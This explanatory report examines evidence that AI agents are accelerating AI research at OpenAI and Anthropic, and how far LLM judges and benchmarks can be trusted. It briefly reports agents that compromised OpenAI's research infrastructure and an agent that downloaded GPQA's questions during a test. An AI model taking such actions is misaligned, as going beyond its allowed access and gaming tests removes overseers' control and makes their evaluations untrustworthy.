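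OpenAI's figures make the intern claim credible as a description of what agents can do. They are much weaker evidence about the pace of research, and OpenAI expects overall progress to lag behind these metrics. Agents can also delay research. On 20 July, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release stopped for two weeks.

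### Tasks that agents finish alone

OpenAI published a second set of figures on 18 November. The new post, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), has the subtitle "The jagged frontier" and separates inputs, such as agent use, from the research process and its outputs. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI estimated that agents completed these shares of tasks without human intervention:

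| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The shares at least doubled in seven months. OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they give the agents, so the increase does not measure improvement in the agents alone. The shares could rise with the same model if people learned to choose more suitable tasks, while the increase would understate the improvement if people chose more ambitious ones.

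Agents' success rates varied widely by task. Between August and mid-October, they succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run and serve finished models. Udinmwen (2026), in TechRadar, treats the other 75% as failures, though some may have succeeded after a person stepped in.

A simple calculation shows what such rates could mean for a researcher's time. Suppose a task would take a person three hours, checking the agent's attempt takes half an hour, and the person redoes every failed attempt from scratch:

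| Agent succeeds without help | Average human time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 2.75 hours | 1.1 |
| 46% | 2.12 hours | 1.4 |
| 79% | 1.13 hours | 2.7 |

These speed-ups may be underestimates, because a failed attempt often contains usable work, or overestimates, because half an hour may not be enough to find a subtle error. Either way, at a success rate of 25%, a researcher gains almost nothing by delegating such a task unless a few hints are enough to fix most of the failed attempts.

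OpenAI also asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount or 30% of its computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do about as much as ten without, or 1.7 times as much per person. The question was hypothetical, and METR's first trial gives reason to be wary of such judgments, but a 1.7-fold gain is modest compared with the growth in use. Median daily use had reached $2,400 by October, 62% more than in September. OpenAI says that switching to more expensive models can account for part of such increases.

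### Anthropic's code, surveys and share of work

Anthropic's output figures are larger. The company's *When AI builds itself* reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. Kwa (2026), of METR, asked what an eightfold increase would imply about research.

Suppose every project needs fixed amounts of coding and other work, and each used to take half of an engineer's time. Even if coding became instantaneous, the engineer could complete only twice as many projects, and so write twice as much code. An eightfold increase does not fit this model, so engineers must be using code in place of other work, or writing code they would not have bothered with before.

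Kwa tried several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled a researcher's effective output. The models assume that a line of code is as good and as concise as it was before 2025, which is doubtful, because agents make long programs easy to produce. Kwa notes that others at METR disagree with the conclusion. In the online discussion of Kwa's post, one participant said they could test more product ideas than before but found good ones about as often. If research works the same way, much of the extra code goes into ideas that fail.

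Anthropic has also asked its staff how much AI helps them. In May 2026 METR (2026) reviewed the company's February risk report and concluded that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk. METR criticised the survey's sample size and its vaguely detailed, poorly worded questions, and cited its own research on how hard it is to get accurate answers to such surveys. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research raised similar doubts about a survey involving a later model, and wanted to know exactly what Anthropic had asked and how long people had spent on their answers. *My picture of the present in AI*, published shortly before that model was announced, gave an outside estimate much lower than 4x. It put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, up from 1.4 at the start of 2026, but this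 was one observer's judgment, not a measurement.

In September 2026 Anthropic estimated that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so any bias in how they rate Claude's contribution would directly affect it.

The estimate measures how much work Anthropic delegates to Claude, which is hard to convert into speed. If Claude's 26% took no human time and nothing else changed, the staff could do 1 ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35 times, as much work. Time spent supervising Claude would reduce that gain, and Claude's help with the other 74% would increase it. The rapid rise since February is more informative than the exact share, if the models' standard stayed the same throughout.

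### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR got a much closer look for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at the company for 11 weeks. They interviewed around 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, although Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

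METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many benchmarks:

| Analysis | Growth since October 2025, compared with the earlier rate |
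|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other reasonable ways to analyse the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| With models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR offers two explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. Outsiders would also struggle to check the main estimate because it includes internal models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at released models could see a single jump in 2026 and otherwise steady progress.

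Progress can speed up for reasons other than AI assistance. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which are a new kind of product rather than a new way of working. METR likewise thinks other factors probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the current pace, and guesses, with great uncertainty, that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration.

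Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative in reaching these conclusions. Its stated aim was to withhold confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. METR kept the right to disclose that redactions had been made and whether its findings depended on them. According to Mowshowitz, the redacted material includes an analysis of possible bottlenecks. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the full version might not have settled the question either.

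Outside access still revealed information that Anthropic had not made public. The company's public risk report in August had described the acceleration as significant "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version was less certain, giving a central estimate just below 2 and describing a higher figure as plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from the July models were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

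METR's estimate is the best evidence so far that AI is speeding up research, because it concerns the pace of progress and outsiders saw internal data. It applies to one company and to tasks with clear answers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports simply that Anthropic is developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year ago, but the estimate does not cover the messier work that agents still do badly, such as choosing what to study.

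### How much faster would people have to work?

If AI has doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic, it must have more than doubled the speed of the researchers' work, because progress also depends on computing power. Cotra (2026) tries to estimate the researchers' speedup in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the assessment or see the redacted material.

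A model's capabilities depend on how much computing power is used to train it and how efficiently the software uses that power. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, software has to improve more than twice as fast for capabilities to improve twice as fast. Cotra estimates that software would have to improve about two to three times as fast, after allowing for uncertainty about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

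Finding better software in turn takes both labour and computing power for experiments. In the simple model that Cotra uses, the two are equally important:

rate of software improvement ∝ √(labour × experiment compute)

If experiment compute follows its previous trend, doubling the rate of improvement takes 4 times as much labour, and tripling it takes 9 times. Good ideas also get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra raises the estimate to about 10. In informal reports, Anthropic staff put their own gain at about 12 times.

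The agreement between the two numbers is not strong confirmation, because staff reports are the kind of evidence METR has found unreliable and the calculation depends heavily on how much labour is assumed to matter. If labour had an exponent of 0.8 instead of 0.5, speeding up software improvement two to three times would take only 2.4 to 3.9 times as much labour, before any allowance for ideas getting harder to find. Cotra acknowledges that the true figure could be much higher or lower.

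The earlier calculation in reverse explains how employees could honestly report enormous gains while their company's models improve only twice as fast. Computing power is the part of the work that does not speed up.

### Scientists outside AI companies

A doubling of speed in AI research, where experiments run on computers, is weak evidence of the speedup in fields where researchers wait for cells to grow or patients to recover. There is much less evidence from these and other sciences.

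*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial of whether language models help people in a real laboratory. Over eight weeks, 153 novices attempted a series of biology tasks, some with access to language models and the rest with only the ordinary internet. About 5% of those with language models completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about 7% of the others, a difference that could easily be chance. Those with language models did somewhat better on most individual tasks. The trial involved beginners and models from 2025, so it cannot show how much a current agent would help an experienced biologist. Its results are still a reason not to assume that a model that scores well on biology questions will be as useful in laboratory work.

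Studies of publications find larger effects. *Scientific Production in the Era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used signs of machine-written text to identify when researchers started using language models. Afterwards, these researchers posted about a third more papers on arXiv than similar authors who had not started, and the increase was larger in biology and the social sciences. The study also found that polished prose became a less useful sign of a good paper. Because it measures output, its results don't show that research itself got faster, since a chatbot can raise the number of papers just by reducing the time spent writing.

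*Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists' impact but contract science's focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) goes further back in time, covering 41 million papers and counting older machine-learning methods as AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not and received nearly five times as many citations. Part of the difference may be because productive, well-funded scientists are more likely to adopt new tools. The study also found that AI use was associated with a range of topics about 5% narrower across science as a whole, which a count of papers would not show.

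## How far can the assessments themselves be trusted?

Language models grade most of the reports and papers in tests of AI research systems, because human grading is slow and expensive. The results are only as reliable as those grades and the tests that use them.

### Agreement beyond chance

Evaluators usually check a judge by having experts mark some of the same work. The percentage of matching verdicts can mislead when a fault is rare. Suppose an expert and a judge each examine the same 100 papers for invented results:

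| | Expert finds invented results | Expert finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Judge finds invented results | 10 | 10 |
| Judge finds none | 10 | 70 |

They agree on 80 papers. But each flags 20% of the papers, so even if the judge picked its 20% at random, they would agree on about 68% (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.8). *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.375

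Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. A judge that passed every paper would also agree with the expert on 80 of them, but its kappa would be 0.

Fei and colleagues compared two judges on 50 AutoResearchEval runs that experts had labelled for 45 kinds of failure. Claude Opus 5, which read only the transcript and answered once, reached a kappa of 0.53. An agent that could also open the code, data and logs reached 0.75. It found 80.7% of the failures the experts had marked, compared with 63.5% for the transcript-only judge.

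The second judge also followed a detailed rubric, so access to the files may not explain the whole gain. Still, Luo and colleagues' reviewing model did no better than guessing until it received logs and code, and *AJ-Bench* (2026) found that judges that could inspect an agent's working environment generally did better than those that only read text. The experts agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.85, but they reached it in a fifth round of labelling, after repeatedly revising the categories, so experts new to the categories would probably agree less.

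Automated judges do best on narrow questions. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents a platform for analysing brain scans, reports that people confirmed 261 of 272 automated verdicts on questions such as whether evidence supported a claim.

### Can a model judge a whole paper?

Sakana AI reports that The AI Scientist's automated reviewer has a *balanced accuracy* of 69% at predicting whether a conference accepted or rejected a paper. This is the average of its success rates on accepted papers and on rejected papers, and guessing would score 50%.

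Suppose the reviewer is right about 69% of both kinds, and it reads 1,000 papers submitted to a conference that accepts 32%, as ICLR did in 2025:

| | Conference accepts | Conference rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Automated reviewer accepts | 221 | 211 |
| Automated reviewer rejects | 99 | 469 |

The conference would accept only 51% of the papers that the reviewer rated favourably. A favourable rating for a single paper therefore raises its estimated chance of acceptance from about one in three to about one in two. An average over hundreds of papers can still show that one system writes better papers than another, as long as the reviewer isn't biased towards either.

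Sakana AI says its automated reviewer matches human performance. In their October 2026 survey, *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues object that the first test, in 2024, compared the reviewer's results on ICLR papers with human results from NeurIPS. The newer claim also relies partly on NeurIPS figures. Conference decisions are partly random, so no reviewer could predict them perfectly.

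Automated reviewers that can predict decisions may still miss mistakes. The survey describes an experiment by Dycke and Gurevych, who made 391 damaging edits to the reasoning in 133 papers, along with 540 harmless edits. The automated reviewers did not respond significantly more to the damaging edits than to the harmless ones. This is a serious weakness if a research system relies on such a reviewer to judge when a paper is ready.

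### Do judges agree with experts about research reports?

In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026) had experts compare reports from six systems on computer science questions. Two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs, counting a tie as a separate verdict. The benchmark's judge agreed with the experts on 51.6%, which is close to the rate between experts only because the experts often disagreed with each other.

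The judge's rankings matched the experts' more closely for systems than for individual reports, with rank correlations of 0.40 and 0.25. The judge agreed with experts on 65.0% of pairs when they chose questions near their field, but on 57.3% when they wrote questions about topics they knew intimately. These rates come from only 60 and 75 pairs, so the difference is uncertain.

Hwang and colleagues also collected figures from other benchmarks, including OpenScholar and ResearchQA, which test answers to scholarly questions:

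| Benchmark | Experts agree with each other | Judge agrees with experts |
|---|---|---|
| ScholarQA-CS2 (Hwang and colleagues' own test) | 55.0% | 51.6% |
| OpenScholar | 68% | 50% |
| DeepResearch Bench | 68.4% | 71.3% |
| ResearchQA | 84% | 75% |

Agreement rises when the reports differ more in quality, so these percentages do not show which benchmark has the best judge. In finance, *FinResearchBench II* (2026) found a kappa of 0.69 between judges and analysts on 4,052 items, higher than the 0.62 among the analysts.

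Long reports are particularly hard for LLM judges to assess. In *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) tested judges on documents averaging more than 9,000 tokens. The best combination of model and instructions matched the human verdicts 67% of the time, and the average across all 32 combinations was 56%. Rubrics raised accuracy on DeepResearch Bench reports from 55% to 71%, but lowered it on some other tasks.

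In one case, a user asked how to simulate an electric field around a catalyst when the molecule's orientation is uncertain. The report ran to about 12,000 tokens but gave the orientation problem only a few sentences. Qwen3-Max scored the report 9.26, while people scored it 5.87. Some judges also gave a different verdict when the order of two documents was reversed. GPT-5.2 did so on 55.6% of pairs of medical reviews.

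Evaluators can't assume that a newer model will be a better judge. In *ReplicatorBench* (2026), GPT-4o's marks correlated more strongly with human marks than GPT-5's (0.66 against 0.53). For the investment reports, however, Haque and colleagues found that GPT-5 was the best of three judges. On OpenAI's reports, it matched the experts on 75% of pairs, compared with 45% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 30% for Claude Sonnet 4.

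Using several AI judges doesn't solve the problem if they share the same preferences. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five AI judges with three human ones. On task quality, agreement between the models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people, but on two more subjective criteria it was 58% and 66% as high. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying a rubric made AI judges agree more with each other but not with people.

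### Answers that leak into the test

A test is unreliable if the agent already has the answers, even if the judge makes no mistakes. The agent that downloaded all 448 GPQA questions left evidence in its code, but a model that remembers an answer from its training data may leave none. AIRS-Bench, for example, gives agents 20 machine-learning problems from the literature. On four of them, at least one agent run beat the best published result, but Zhang and colleagues note that the benchmark does not rule out that the models had seen the material in training.

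One easy way to check an assessment is to remove the information that the task supposedly requires. In DiscoveryBench, an agent has to find a relationship in a dataset. Llama 3, an old model, scored 12.1 out of 100 when it could analyse the data and 11.5 when it couldn't. Nearly all of its low score could therefore have come from prior knowledge or clues in the question and the data description, rather than from analysis.

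Unpublished questions are the best protection, which is why the shadow evaluations used them. When a test has to use published findings, its designers can hide the source paper and read the agent's trajectories for signs that it found the paper anyway. They can't check as directly whether the model remembers the findings from training, so old public questions become weaker evidence with each new model.

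### Comparisons that a maker controls

When Google launched Deep Research Max in April 2026, it compared the agent with GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. The Decoder's *Google launches Deep Research and Deep Research Max agents* points out that Google left out GPT-5.4 Pro, OpenAI's strongest search model at the time. OpenAI had reported 89.3% for that model on BrowseComp, compared with 82.7% for GPT-5.4. Google also listed a lower score for Opus 4.6 than the 84% Anthropic had reported. Anthropic had turned reasoning off because the model scored higher without it, while Google used a high reasoning setting.

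A customer who saw only Google's chart would have underestimated its competitors. The Decoder does not say Google's numbers are wrong, though, and a company can reasonably test every rival through the same interface.

Perplexity had even more control over *DRACO*, since it supplied the requests, oversaw the rubrics, chose the judge and ranked its own product first. It found that requests with fuller context tended to succeed in its own product, and then chose which kinds of detail to add to users' requests. That may have favoured Perplexity, although detailed instructions probably help other systems too.

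Perplexity's product with Opus 4.6 came first with all three judges, scoring 70.5% with Gemini 3 Pro, 50.4% with GPT-5.2 and 75.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper calls the ranking stable, which is true only near the top. OpenAI's o3 product beat plain Claude Opus 4.5 with one judge and lost to it with the other two.

Independent tests are usually more convincing than developers' own, but the people who run them can also be biased, especially when they grade answers to questions they have already answered themselves.

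### Is it the model or the harness?

*DRACO* also shows how easily a model can get credit for the software around it. Perplexity tested Claude Opus 4.5 inside its own product and with Anthropic's standard search and code tools:

| Judge | Standard tools | Perplexity's product | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 46.7% | 67.2% | 20.5 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 31.9% | 43.3% | 11.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 58.7% | 70.3% | 11.6 points |

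The harness made a large difference with every judge, but the size of the gain depended heavily on the judge. With the main judge, Gemini 3 Pro, upgrading from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6 with standard tools added 13.1 points, and moving Opus 4.5 into Perplexity's product added more. A headline such as "Opus 4.5 scores 67%" would therefore be misleading without the name of the harness.

A small gap between two systems' scores may also disappear if the test is repeated, given how much scores varied between identical runs in the tests by Wiedmann and colleagues.

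### How common are the safeguards?

Zhang and colleagues give no overall totals for human checks, repeated runs or cost reporting, but their tables allow a rough count for the nine end-to-end projects they cover, including The AI Scientist and DeepScientist:

| Safeguard | Projects with it on record |
|---|---|
| Human check of some outputs or scores | 6 of 9 |
| Repeated runs | 3 of 9 |
| Costs or a spending limit | 4 of 9 |

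The entries are summaries, so some projects may have done more than their entries record. The three projects without a human check use programs to score results, so they have less need for one. Human checks are also common for deep-research benchmarks. Hwang and colleagues found that 12 of 17 compared their scores with people's.

A check may cover only part of the scoring. In FIRE-Bench, which asks agents to rediscover published findings, people checked whether the scoring software had extracted the agents' claims correctly, but not whether it had compared them correctly with the original findings. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators need to validate a judge on each property it scores, because one that recognises a well-organised report may be poor at checking citations.

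Scores also depend on how many attempts are counted. On MLE-bench, OpenAI's o1-preview reached medal level in 16.9% of single attempts, but when it had eight attempts at each competition, it reached that level at least once in 34.1% of competitions. Counting the best of several attempts can also favour people. In RE-Bench, experts scored twice as high as agents when both had 32 hours in total, but the human score was the best of four separate eight-hour attempts, and nobody worked on one problem for 32 hours.

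Older agent benchmarks report costs less often. *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves* (Naser Moghadasi, 2026) found that none of eight well-known agent benchmark papers gave the cost of running the models, and none fully specified the test environment. Without the costs, it is hard to tell whether a higher score reflects a better agent or a bigger budget. The sample is small and one researcher designed the audit, but anyone can check the papers for these omissions.

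### The case for automatic grading

Many of these tests would not exist without model judges. *DRACO* has 3,934 criteria, and Perplexity marked seven systems five times each, which required almost 138,000 verdicts. At one minute per verdict, a person would need about 2,300 hours, or more than a year of full-time work. The experts used by Hwang and colleagues took 45 to 50 minutes just to read and rank three reports.

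Judges are also consistent. When the same judge marked the same *DRACO* reports five times, a system's average score typically varied by less than half a point. A human panel would struggle to match that over thousands of criteria. But consistent judges aren't necessarily accurate, since two equally consistent ones gave Perplexity's product scores 20 points apart.

Evaluators can get much of this benefit while reducing the errors. One way is to simplify the scoring. In *DRBench Pro* (2026), three judges gave each criterion one of three verdicts, and all three judges agreed better with human-reviewed labels when the researchers counted "satisfied" as met and the other two verdicts as unmet. Another way is to keep only criteria on which three judges agree, as *FinResearchBench II* does. Analysts were also divided on 60% of the items that split the judges, so this removes many ambiguous criteria,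 but it may also remove difficult questions of judgment that matter to a specialist.

If a judge is biased, people can estimate the bias by marking a small random sample. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes a method of this kind. In its simplest form:

corrected average = judge's average on all reports + (people's average on the sample − judge's average on the sample)

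Suppose a judge gives 1,000 reports an average of 70. People mark a random 50 of them and give an average of 58, while the judge's average for the same 50 is 66. The corrected average is 70 + (58 − 66) = 62, with some uncertainty because the sample is small. Evaluators should sample each system separately, because a judge that favors long reports will overrate a wordy system more than a concise one. A judge can have this bias even if its scores correlate well with human marks overall. In the paper's constructed example, such a judge rewarded length, which hid the benefit of plainer writing.

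An evaluator comparing products should also name the model, harness, settings and cost, run each system several times, and publish the resulting reports. Others can then score the same reports with a different judge, or read a few themselves.
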